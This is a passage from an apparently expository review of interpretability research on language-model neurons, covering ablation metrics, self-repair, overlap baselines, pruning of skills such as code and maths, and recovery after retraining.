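$$\mathrm{Necessity}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{-R} - \mathrm{acc}_{-S}}{\mathrm{acc}}$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the intact model's accuracy, and the subscripts mark the ablated neurons. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% without $R$ and to 35% without $S$, necessity is 45/90, or 0.5. Accuracy can understate the damage when a task has only two answers. Gemma 2 2B scores 64% on the paper's true-or-false logic problems, so an ablation that reduced it to guessing would lower accuracy by only about 14 points. The control also isn't matched to $S$ by layer. A stricter control would draw its random neurons from the same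 layers as $S$, since some layers may be more fragile than others.

Necessity doesn't show that $S$ contains everything the task needs. For that, one ablates the rest of the model. Write $m(S)$ for the value of the metric when only $S$ is left intact, $m(\bar S)$ when everything except $S$ is intact, $m(M)$ for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ when nothing is intact. Arora and colleagues then use

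$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness tests whether $S$ is sufficient for the task, and a perfect set scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the ablated remainder includes neurons that work against the right answer. Completeness is the share of the performance that survives without $S$, so despite its name, it should be 0.

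Both scores depend on what "nothing intact" means. Suppose the metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and the intact model scores 3. Mean-ablating everything might bring the metric to about 0, while taking every activation from the sentence with a singular subject would bring it to about −3. A set that produces equal logits for the two verbs would then have a faithfulness of 0 on the first baseline and 0.5 on the second. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* uses the second kind of baseline and accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85, which in this example would be a logit difference of 2.1.

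### Twelve neurons that beat the random control

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives a good reason to use more than a random control. The paper starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing an 18-neuron "Lion King" group from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. Yavuz didn't test those neurons, but ran similar experiments on smaller models with groups of 12, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

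In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz searched two layers for the neurons that most reduced the margin when zeroed, where the margin is the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged. The effect of zeroing neurons together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The subsets that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for other wordings, and zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

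Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. Mean ablation had no effect either. The activations were nearly constant across questions. They typically had a size of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from their average over the other questions, so zeroing had removed a large $\mu_k$ and almost no $\delta_k$. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after the two options swapped places.

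These neurons evidently don't carry the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but they could still contribute to the task. As with minimal pairs, the swap can't reveal a neuron that is equally active on both inputs, such as one that detects a two-option question and promotes answering with a letter. A test of a claim about a task should therefore take its replacement values from a different task, preferably one in the same format.

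The second study uses two-step questions whose wrong answers are informative. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires going from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and kept, for each model, those where it answered the full question and both single steps correctly and with some confidence. This left 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz then replaced the activations of 12 neurons at the last token of the full question with their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

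After patching, the models gave the intermediate answer (such as "Simba") a higher logit than the right one (such as "Scar") on 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions. Patching random neurons in the same way never did this. Over all the questions, the intermediate answer's logit rose by a median of 4.1 and the right answer's fell by a median of 3.7. Zeroing a group of neurons chosen for zeroing mainly lowered the right answer's logit. Unlike in the first study, the groups were specific to their own questions. Patching them shifted the margin by more than 150% on those questions but by only 9% to 18% on other two-step questions.

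Part of the effect was still disruption, since values from a two-step question unrelated to Simba also lowered the margin, by 85% to 92%. The source question's answer is "Simba", so the patched neurons may carry the word the model is about to write rather than an intermediate step in its reasoning.

The full group was rarely needed. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. Often, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Among questions where the full group could change the answer, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. It was more common when the model was initially unsure (13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, against 4 of 13 above), but Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing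 some of the data. The models are small, there was only one random group per question, and the interventions covered only the last token. Even so, if removing a set of neurons changes the answer, it clearly doesn't follow that the model needs exactly those neurons.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also make neurons look less important than they are. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, which made up for part of the lost contribution. The model had been trained without dropout, so this backup was not a result of units being randomly switched off during training.

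Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside its influence on later layers. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, though the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

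They identified two mechanisms. One is the normalisation step before the final matrix, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. They roughly estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation distorts the normalisation most. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank the stream on every token they examined, while resampling did so on 91% of tokens.

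The other mechanism, anti-erasure, involves feedforward neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to this repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing takes over at all, because the opposing neurons are already at work in the intact model. They asked four models whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two feedforward neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. They then moved these core neurons along a scale $\lambda$, where +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the opposite statement and 0 is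 the midpoint. The contribution of a later unit $r$ followed a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 later units they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative slope. A true backup would stay flat until the signal had mostly gone and then switch on. Lines fitted at three points on the scale also predicted the response at points in between fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation here, perhaps because swapping in the opposite value doesn't shrink the stream as deletion does. The tests mainly used one task with a one-word answer, so the results may not explain self-repair in general.

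Another problem with zeroing is that it can reverse or strengthen a neuron's signal instead of removing it. On their scale, setting a neuron to the value $v$ puts it at $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$, where $m$ is the midpoint of its activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its activation on the opposite statement minus that on the original. Suppose a neuron has the activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Zeroing it on the true statement gives $\lambda = -2$, which reverses its signal and pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does. Zeroing it on the false statement gives $\lambda = +2$, twice the normal signal for "false".

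Whichever account is right, a small drop in performance after ablation doesn't prove that a neuron plays no part in the task. Rushing and Nanda think this is manageable for circuit studies, because a few components matter so much that they stand out even after partial repair, though borderline ones may be misclassified. Full redundancy is harder to deal with. If two groups of neurons can each do the task, ablating only one doesn't reduce performance, so neither looks necessary until someone ablates both.

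### Does the set recur, and does it serve only this task?

A set that matters on average might describe no single example well. Li and Subramani find a circuit $C_i$ for each of $n$ examples and keep the units that appear in at least a share $P$ of them, which gives the task's set $S_P$. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that this set covers:

$$\mathrm{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

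If four examples have the circuits {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6}, {1, 3, 7, 8} and {1, 2, 9, 10}, the common set at $P$ = 50% is {1, 2, 3}. This set covers three-quarters of the first circuit and half of each of the others, so Reuse@50% is 56%. At $P$ = 100%, only neuron 1 remains, and reuse falls to 25%.

High reuse doesn't make the set specific, since a neuron that every task needs will recur on every example. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researchers ablate task $B$'s set. With $T$ tasks in all, Li and Subramani define

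$$\mathrm{Specificity\ gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that other tasks' neurons matter to $A$ about as much as its own do. The formula measures only damage to $A$, so it misses any effect that $A$'s neurons have on other tasks. If ablating the arithmetic neurons lowered scores by 40 points on both arithmetic and verb agreement, and ablating the agreement neurons lowered the arithmetic score by 2, the gap for arithmetic would be 38 even though its neurons matter just as much to verb agreement.

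Filling in all four cells avoids this. In this invented example, the numbers are points of accuracy lost:

| | Arithmetic | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the arithmetic neurons | 40 | 3 |
| Ablate the agreement neurons | 2 | 35 |

The top row alone shows a single dissociation, which may arise only because arithmetic is the more fragile task and almost any damage to the model hurts it first. If so, ablating the agreement neurons should also hurt arithmetic more than agreement, but the bottom row shows the reverse. Together the rows form a double dissociation, which a difference in fragility alone can't explain.

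*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies this test to groups of directions in recurrent networks, comparing the drop in performance on the intended task with the drop on the other task. Han and colleagues ran the test both ways on Qwen2.5-32B. Replacing the language neurons' activations with their values on altered inputs lowered performance by 19.6 points on language tasks and 0.4 on the rest, while ablating other domains' neurons lowered language performance by 0.4 points. With mean ablation, the drop on language tasks shrank to 6.2 points, but the pattern held.

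A double dissociation still doesn't rule out a large shared mechanism, since minimal pairs can miss the neurons that two tasks share. Cross-task faithfulness is more sensitive to sharing. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* keeps task $A$'s set, ablates everything else and runs task $B$:

$$F_{A \to B} = \frac{m_B(S_A) - m_B(\varnothing)}{m_B(M) - m_B(\varnothing)}$$

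A high score means that $A$'s set is enough to perform $B$. Two sets can have few neurons in common and still score well if those few account for most of the performance on $B$. The measure is asymmetric, since $A$'s set may be enough for $B$ but not the reverse. It also favors larger sets.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Overlap needs no further ablation once the sets are known, but the number means little without a baseline. Suppose a model has $N$ neurons and two tasks each select a fraction $p$ of them at random. A given neuron is in both sets with probability $p^2$, so the sets share about $p^2N$ neurons. Together they contain $2pN - p^2N$, because adding the two sizes counts the shared neurons twice. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

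$$J \approx \frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

If two sets each contain a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the neurons, their expected overlap (the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either) is about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.05% for $p$ = 0.1%, 5.3% for 10%, and 25% for 40%. An overlap of 20% is therefore far above chance if each set contains 0.1% of the neurons, but below chance if each contains 40%.

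Beating this baseline is easy with small sets. Two random sets of 350 neurons in a model with 350,000 would share 0.35 neurons on average, and three or more less than 1% of the time. Sharing three neurons out of 350 would therefore be statistically significant, but hardly evidence of a common mechanism. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* reports that nearly all of its overlaps between circuits were significantly above uniform chance, but cautions that this result depends on how one models a random circuit.

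Under the uniform model, a neuron in any layer is equally likely to rank high, but Li and Subramani found circuits mostly in the later layers. If the neurons for both tasks all lie in the same quarter of the model, a set that makes up 10% of the whole makes up 40% of that quarter. Chance overlap is then 25% instead of 5.3%, even if the two sets are independent within that quarter. In general, if each set contains a fraction $p_l$ of the $n_l$ neurons in layer $l$, the expected number in common is $\sum_l n_l p_l^2$. For a fixed set size, this is smallest when the fraction is the same in every layer. A fairer baseline therefore draws as many random neurons from each layer as the real sets contain there.

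Clustering probably doesn't explain the 3.0% overlap that Han and colleagues found between tasks in different domains. Their sets each contain 0.1% of the neurons, so even if both sets came entirely from the same quarter of the model, chance overlap would be only 0.2%. It would reach 3.0% only if both sets lay within the same 2% of the model, or about one layer in sixty. Some neurons therefore seem to matter across domains, but we can't tell from a layer-by-layer baseline whether they perform a common computation or simply have a large effect on every output.

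## Can a capability be removed by deleting neurons?

If a capability depends on its own set of neurons, deleting them should remove it and leave the model's other abilities intact. Researchers have tested this since 2022, first on text classification and later on code, medicine, mathematics and tool use. Deletion can usually damage the chosen ability much more than others, but the others nearly always get worse too, by an amount that depends heavily on which abilities the researchers compare.

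### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

Some of the skill neurons that Wang and colleagues found in RoBERTa-base in 2022 were highly predictive. On SST-2, a dataset of movie reviews, the activation of a single neuron predicted the right label 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the whole model with its trained prompt. To test whether the model relied on such neurons, they added random noise to the activations, starting with the most predictive neurons. On a tweet sentiment task, accuracy fell much faster than when they added the noise in random order. It also fell faster when they ranked the neurons by how predictive they were on either of two other sentiment tasks, so these neurons seem to be used for sentiment in general.

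Wang and colleagues then ran a rough test of whether a small set of neurons was enough to perform a task. In the top nine of the twelve layers, they kept only the best 2% of neurons active and froze the rest at their average activation. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2 and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The drops were this small partly because the bottom three layers and all the attention heads stayed intact, and because each task only required choosing among a few labels.

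In 2023, Pochinkov tried to measure the separability of an open-ended skill, writing code, by deleting neurons step by step and plotting accuracy on code against accuracy on general text. Separability is 0% if both fall together and 100% if one falls to zero before the other changes. Meta's larger OPT and Galactica models scored about 65% to 75%. Separating Python from code in general was harder, with scores below 10% in the smallest models and 25% to 35% in those with 6.7 billion parameters. These were rough estimates, and the general text still contained some code.

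In 2024, Song and colleagues tested eight narrower tasks. For each task, they scaled down the activations of the 5% of neurons they had identified in Llama-2-7B-chat. Average accuracy on the target task fell from 56.8% to 13.8%, while inhibiting random neurons left it at 55.3%. But accuracy on the other seven tasks also fell, from 56.8% to 26.8%. Their definition of a task-specific neuron requires a minimal effect on other tasks, and a 30-point drop is far from minimal. Inhibiting the neurons for cause-and-effect classification lowered accuracy more on the other tasks (27 points) than on the target (19 points).

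Some of the scores are too low to reflect the loss of a skill alone. When the task was to label tweets as positive or negative, accuracy fell to 3.3%, although guessing would give about 50%. A model that could no longer judge sentiment should still produce one of the two labels, but in an example from the paper, the inhibited model wrote a fragment of text beginning "Finally Miley". Many of these neurons probably helped the model answer in the required form, which would also explain the damage to other tasks. This fits how Song and colleagues chose the neurons, from gradients at the chat markers. Amplifying the neurons raised accuracy on five of the eight tasks, mostly by very little, but lowered the average from 56.8% to 54.0%.

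### Selective pruning of code

Pochinkov and Schoots extended the 2023 experiment into a more systematic study of five model families. They deleted 2% of the feedforward neurons in each of 50 steps, until none were left. Each time, they chose the remaining neurons with the highest ratio scores for code against general text, then tested how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

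In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, deleting neurons selected for their importance to code reduced accuracy on code by about 35% and accuracy on general text by 5%. Further deletion brought the reductions to about 80% and 20%. If coding had its own neurons, code accuracy would have fallen to its minimum before general accuracy fell at all, and if all neurons were equally general, the two would have fallen together. The result lies in between, and the deletions became less selective as they continued. Code accuracy fell seven times as much as general accuracy in the first stage, but only three times as much in the second. Evidently, few neurons that matter mainly for code remain well before the ability is gone. The decline was also fairly smooth, with no sudden drop at which a coding module seemed to have been removed.

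The separation is real but partial, and the accompanying loss of general ability is large. The smaller OPT-1.3B predicts about 51% of tokens in general text correctly, and losing one-fifth of that accuracy would bring it down to 41%. However, these figures measure how well one ranking of neurons separates the abilities, and a better ranking might separate them further. The choice of activity measure made little difference for OPT but a substantial difference for Galactica, which suggests that the ranking still matters.

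Accuracy can be a misleading measure here because many tokens, such as commas and line breaks, are easy to predict. When Pochinkov and Schoots excluded the 50 most common tokens and counted any answer among the model's top ten as correct, pruning looked slightly more selective. In the largest OPT model, pruning increased perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, 64-fold on code and twofold on general text. Each doubling of perplexity adds one bit of error per token, so the error rose by six bits on code and one bit on general text.

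The largest gap between the fall on code and the fall on general text was 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B, 58.3 in a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa, 52.4 in Galactica-1.3B and 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B. Attention neurons gave smaller gaps in all of these except Pythia. The result also depended on which two abilities were being separated. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, as one would expect if pruning picks up differences between inputs, since Python shares most of its conventions with other programming languages. In vision transformers, which classify images, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising everything else.

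Pochinkov and Schoots also tried ranking the neurons only once, on the intact model. This worked about as well at first, but later deletions sometimes improved the model's predictions on code. That couldn't happen if the model simply had a set of neurons for coding.

Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned Llama 2 7B to make it produce fewer toxic comments. Deleting 0.5% of its feedforward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons reduced toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero, while its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. To their surprise, deleting the same number of neurons again reduced the MMLU score to zero and left the model producing garbled text. They suspect that the second step removed a few "critical neurons" with very large activations, which affect the normalisation of the whole residual stream. An ability can therefore disappear suddenly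 after a small deletion even if the deleted neurons had no special connection with it.

The paper leaves open whether a model that loses its coding ability loses the principles of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like code. Its accuracy measure can't distinguish the two losses, because predicting the next token of a program requires both abilities.

### Which subjects fall together in Mistral 7B

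Comparing two abilities can't show how a model divides up many, so Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied a similar method to Mistral 7B using 19 collections of text. For each collection, they deleted the feedforward neurons most active on it relative to general text until accuracy on that collection had fallen by about 20%. On average, they had to delete 3.4% of the neurons. They then tested each damaged model on all the other collections and on the MMLU subjects.

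Many of the results are intuitive. Deleting the neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles, reduced accuracy to 65% of its original level in professional medicine, 70% in college biology and 75% in anatomy, but left high-school world history at 99%. Deleting the neurons for ArXiv, a collection of scientific preprints, affected a broader range of subjects, including astronomy (68%), econometrics (71%) and machine learning (76%). Some expected effects did not appear. Deleting the neurons for FreeLaw, a collection of court opinions, did not reduce accuracy in professional law.

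The damage between two collections was often lopsided. In this table, each percentage is the share of the original accuracy that remained:

| Collections A and B | B after deleting A's neurons | A after deleting B's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts | 84% | 88% |
| StackExchange and code | 76% | 86% |
| Patents and chemistry | 78% | 100% |
| PhilPapers and EuroParl | 44% | 98% |

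Deleting the neurons for patents hurt performance on chemistry as much as deleting chemistry's own neurons did (79%), but deleting the chemistry neurons had no effect on patents. This could be because patents draw on many kinds of technical knowledge, of which chemistry is only one. In the last row, deleting the neurons for philosophy papers hurt performance on EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, far more than deleting EuroParl's own neurons did (78%). EuroParl covers many languages, so the philosophy neurons may have included some that the model needs for languages other than English, but Pochinkov and colleagues didn't test any explanation. The neurons most active on a text, relative to other texts, are not always the ones the model most needs for it.

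Some scores appeared to improve after deletion. For example, deleting the code neurons raised the abstract algebra score to 118% of its original level, but this is probably noise. All the scores reported for the subject are close to multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the intact model answered 28 questions correctly. The test has 100 four-option questions, so the model was barely doing better than guessing, and the improvement amounts to five questions.

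In a vision transformer, using the same method to delete the neurons for one category again hurt the recognition of similar ones. Deleting the neurons for fish, for example, also hurt the recognition of aquatic mammals and reptiles. When Pochinkov and colleagues pruned enough neurons to remove 80% of the accuracy on a category instead of 50%, the effect became much less specific to that category. They suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, carried enough information to keep the categories recognisable until the damage was general.

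They then compared the selected neurons with clusters produced by MoEfication, a method that uses no information about subjects. It divides each layer's neurons into equal-sized clusters with similar input weights, using 128 clusters per layer in Mistral. If a subject's neurons all fell into as few clusters as possible, this would suggest that the model had something like a physical module for that subject. The selected neurons were more concentrated in a few clusters in trained models than in untrained ones. The match between selected neurons and clusters was better in Mistral's early and late layers than in its middle layers, and best in the early layers of the vision model.

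### Overlap in networks that have learned nothing

Pochinkov and colleagues gave the untrained models the same architecture but random weights, ranked their neurons in the same way, and measured how far the top neurons for each pair of collections overlapped. Their most awkward finding is that the pattern of overlaps was broadly similar to that of the trained model, even though a network with random weights can't write code or answer medical questions. Training made the overlaps in Mistral generally smaller and less extreme, but closely related collections, such as the two from PubMed, overlapped as much as before or more. In the vision model, two categories of vehicles overlapped little before training and much more afterwards.

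Pochinkov and colleagues see this as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network already contains useful subnetworks, which training then refines. A simpler explanation is that, even without training, a neuron responds to whatever inputs happen to align with its random weights. Code is full of brackets and medical articles are full of drug names, so different neurons will be most active on each, and two datasets with similar vocabulary will tend to share their top neurons. The random networks were also presumably new ones, not the starting points of the trained models, so there is no reason to expect neuron 500 in one to correspond to neuron 500 in the other. The random and trained networks are similar in which datasets share top neurons, and this pattern comes largely from the data.

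If this is right, low overlap between the most active neurons for code and for law is weak evidence of how a model organises its abilities. The change in overlap relative to an untrained network is more informative, but one random network per architecture is too little data to estimate it well. The deletion results are stronger evidence, because an untrained network has no accuracy to lose. They show that performance on medical text depends on the neurons that respond to it. But they can't distinguish neurons that contribute to a diagnosis from neurons that only process drug names, because deleting either would reduce accuracy.

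Scores based on predicting the right answer are less vulnerable to this problem. Wang and colleagues found that the best skill neurons in a randomly initialised RoBERTa predicted the sentiment of movie reviews with 52.8% accuracy, barely above chance. In the pretrained model, the figure was 78.1%, even with random prompts instead of trained ones. For news topics, the corresponding figures were 62.7% and 96.0%. For the tweets, however, the best neurons scored about 48% in both networks, where chance is 33%.

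### Pruning mathematics and code models in both directions

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, which their developer had already specialised for maths and code. They ranked the feedforward neurons by how much more active each was on the model's speciality (grade-school maths problems or Python tasks) than on reading comprehension and everyday conversation. They then pruned neurons from either the top or the bottom of the ranking.

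Removing the least selective neurons did fairly little damage at first. The 7-billion-parameter maths model solved 94.5% of test problems when intact, 92.2% without 10% of its neurons and 85.7% without 20%. Removing random neurons always did more harm. When Siam and colleagues removed the most selective neurons instead, the models were close to failure with 5% removed and solved no problems with about 10% removed. These models' replies to the reading and conversation prompts stayed relatively close to those of the intact models. On those prompts, removing the least selective neurons did the most damage.

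This has the form of a double dissociation, which makes it better evidence than a large drop on one task. But the comparison is uneven, because Siam and colleagues scored mathematics and code by whether the answer was right, and the other tasks by how close the reply was in meaning to the intact model's. A wrong answer can be quite similar to a right one. The maths and code tasks also require longer answers, which give a damaged model more chances to make mistakes. At 10%, the models produced incoherent text on their specialities, so they had lost more than the ability to calculate or program. The study also does not show that mathematics and code depend on different neurons. Siam and colleagues left each out of the comparison for the other because earlier work suggested that the two share structure.

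Their results also show that a model can lose a supporting ability while keeping the main one. With 30% of its least selective neurons deleted, the larger maths model repeated itself endlessly in 99.7% of its answers but still solved 68.7% of the problems. It had usually worked out the answer and then failed to stop generating text.

### Neurons that hinder a task

Most pruning studies look only for neurons that help. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, also looked for neurons that reduce the probability of the right answer. Their four tasks were naming the type of an entity, identifying phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. They turned every question into a four-option multiple-choice question and asked it three times, with the options in a different order each time, to reduce the effect of lucky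 guesses. They then used an integrated-gradients score to rank the feedforward neurons by their effect on the probability of the right option relative to the other three.

Li and colleagues weakened a task by setting helpful neurons to zero and doubling the activations of harmful ones. Changing 100 neurons in total, or 0.03% of the feedforward neurons in LLaMA 2 7B, reduced accuracy by 51% on average. Accuracy fell from 60% to about 28% on entities and from 56% to 28% on commonsense questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect. Doing the opposite to strengthen a task raised accuracy by 17%. These figures somewhat overstate the effects, because Li and colleagues tried several mixtures of helpful and harmful neurons and reported the best.

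Doubling harmful neurons alone did about as much damage as zeroing helpful ones (45% and 42%). A model can therefore lose the use of an ability while every neuron that supports it stays in place. Harmful neurons could also explain why Pochinkov and Schoots sometimes saw improvements on code during pruning, since a neuron can be very active on code and still make the predictions worse.

The four tasks shared many of their important neurons. When Li and colleagues intervened on 100 neurons that appeared in more than one task's list, average accuracy across the four tasks fell by 38.5% in LLaMA 2 7B and by 53.0% in Baichuan 2 7B. In Baichuan, intervening on each task's own list had lowered accuracy only slightly more, by 54.2%. In the larger LLaMA 2 13B, intervening on the shared neurons lowered accuracy less than half as much as intervening on the tasks' own lists. All the questions had the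 same multiple-choice format, so the shared neurons may help the model pick an answer letter regardless of the topic.

Once Li and colleagues excluded the shared neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected their own task. But some interventions that improved commonsense reasoning made sentiment classification worse, and vice versa. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each of these neurons serves only one task, because changing such a neuron should not affect any other task.

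### Specialised neurons in agents

In *SKIM*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) divided neurons by their role within a single task. Their models act as agents that call external tools, for example by writing a function's name and arguments in a strict format. This involves three kinds of token: context the model reads, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions; decisions, such as which function to call; and formatting, such as brackets and quotation marks. Choi and colleagues called a feedforward neuron specialised if one kind of token accounted for more than 60% of the sum of the neuron's average squared activations on the three kinds.

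They then zeroed each group in Hammer2.1-3B, a model trained for tool use. Accuracy on two benchmarks fell by 20 to 23 points without the decision neurons and by 14 to 22 points without the context neurons. Zeroing the formatting neurons gave results within about four points of zeroing the same number of random neurons. The formatting neurons may still play a role, but the model didn't need them in this test because separate software blocked any token that would have broken the format. Whether a neuron is necessary thus depends on the rest of the system as well as the task.

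Choi and colleagues found that 15.7% of Hammer's neurons specialised in decisions, compared with 6.8% in the general-purpose Qwen3.5-2B. In both models, more than half of the neurons did not pass the threshold for any of the three kinds of token. Tool use therefore looks more like several jobs than one capability with one set of neurons. Some of these jobs seem to have many specialised neurons, but most neurons seem to take part in more than one job.

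### Does recovery count against the hypothesis?

Pruned models can often regain much of what they lost. Siam and colleagues trained theirs again on about 7,000 examples, using a method (LoRA) that leaves the existing weights in place and adds small trainable matrices to them. These are the percentages of test problems the models solved:

| | Maths 7B | Maths 1.5B | Code 7B | Code 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
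| Intact | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| Without 35% of neurons | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |
| The same, after training | 73.8 | 51.3 | 68.3 | 31.1 |

These models had lost their least selective neurons, which they should need least under the hypothesis, so their recovery doesn't show whether a model can recover from losing its task neurons. Part of the improvement came from learning to end their answers. In the smaller code model, the share of answers that ended in endless repetition fell from 92% to 1.5%.

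A model could have depended on its most selective neurons even if it recovered from their deletion after further training. Training changes the weights and can give other neurons a new function, just as it can teach a model a task it could never do before. A claim that the deleted neurons were necessary concerns only the model as it was when the researchers deleted them.

The speed of recovery is more informative. A hundred examples can't teach a model to program from nothing, so if that is all it takes to bring the ability back, most of the knowledge must have survived the deletion. Choi and colleagues report a striking case. They pruned Qwen3.5-2B by four methods, each with a nominal target of removing 25% of the prunable parts, and retrained it on simple tool calls. They then trained each version on 128 examples of a harder task, HotpotQA, in which an agent has to combine facts from several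 pages. The scores measure how far the answers match the correct ones, out of 100:

| | Unpruned | SKIM | SlimGPT | FLAP | Wanda-sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 128 examples | 43.6 | 20.2 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| After the 128 examples | 60.2 | 59.7 | 32.5 | 30.7 | 26.4 |

SKIM, Choi and colleagues' own method, is designed to keep the neurons that matter for context and decisions. Before the extra training, the models pruned with SKIM and SlimGPT seemed about equally damaged. Afterwards, the SKIM model was almost as good as the unpruned model with the same training, while the SlimGPT model was little more than half as good. Evidently the SKIM model had kept most of the ability despite its low initial score, and the SlimGPT model's loss was more lasting. SKIM also retrains the model differently after pruning, so the choice of neurons may not explain the whole difference.

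This difference is crucial for anyone who wants to remove a dangerous skill, since a skill that returns after 128 examples was never gone. Pochinkov and Schoots recognised the problem and pointed to the anamnesis index, a measure based on how much retraining a model needs to regain its former performance. They didn't apply it because retraining large models is expensive.

A fairer test of the hypothesis would retrain two copies of a maths model, one missing its most selective neurons and the other missing enough random neurons to perform equally badly. If the first copy needed much more training to recover, the selected neurons must have held something specific to mathematics. If both recovered equally fast, the deletion had probably damaged a more general ability, such as writing coherent text.

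## Do language and different kinds of reasoning use different feedforward neurons?

Pruning studies usually compare whichever abilities have convenient datasets. If two of them are hard to separate, as Python and other code were, they may not be different abilities. Neuroscience offers a more principled list. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a strongly interconnected set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that people need for language and that respond selectively to it, whether spoken or written. Other networks become active when people think about what others believe (the theory of mind network), predict how objects will behave (the intuitive physics network) or do something mentally demanding, such as arithmetic or reading code (the multiple demand network). Some of the evidence comes from people with damage confined to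 the language areas, who can lose much of their language and still calculate and reason about other people's beliefs.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova et al., 2023) similarly divides linguistic ability into formal and functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, which the paper ties to the language network in humans. Functional competence means using language to reason, recall facts or understand people.

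### Looking for a "language network" in a transformer

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a localiser. They record brain activity while a person reads sentences and, separately, strings of made-up words, then keep the areas that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did the same with language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They recorded the output of every block and ranked the units by t-value, the difference between a unit's average activation on the two sets divided by the uncertainty of that difference. They called the top 1% the model's "language network". These units are coordinates of the residual stream, not feedforward or attention neurons, and each sums contributions from many neurons.

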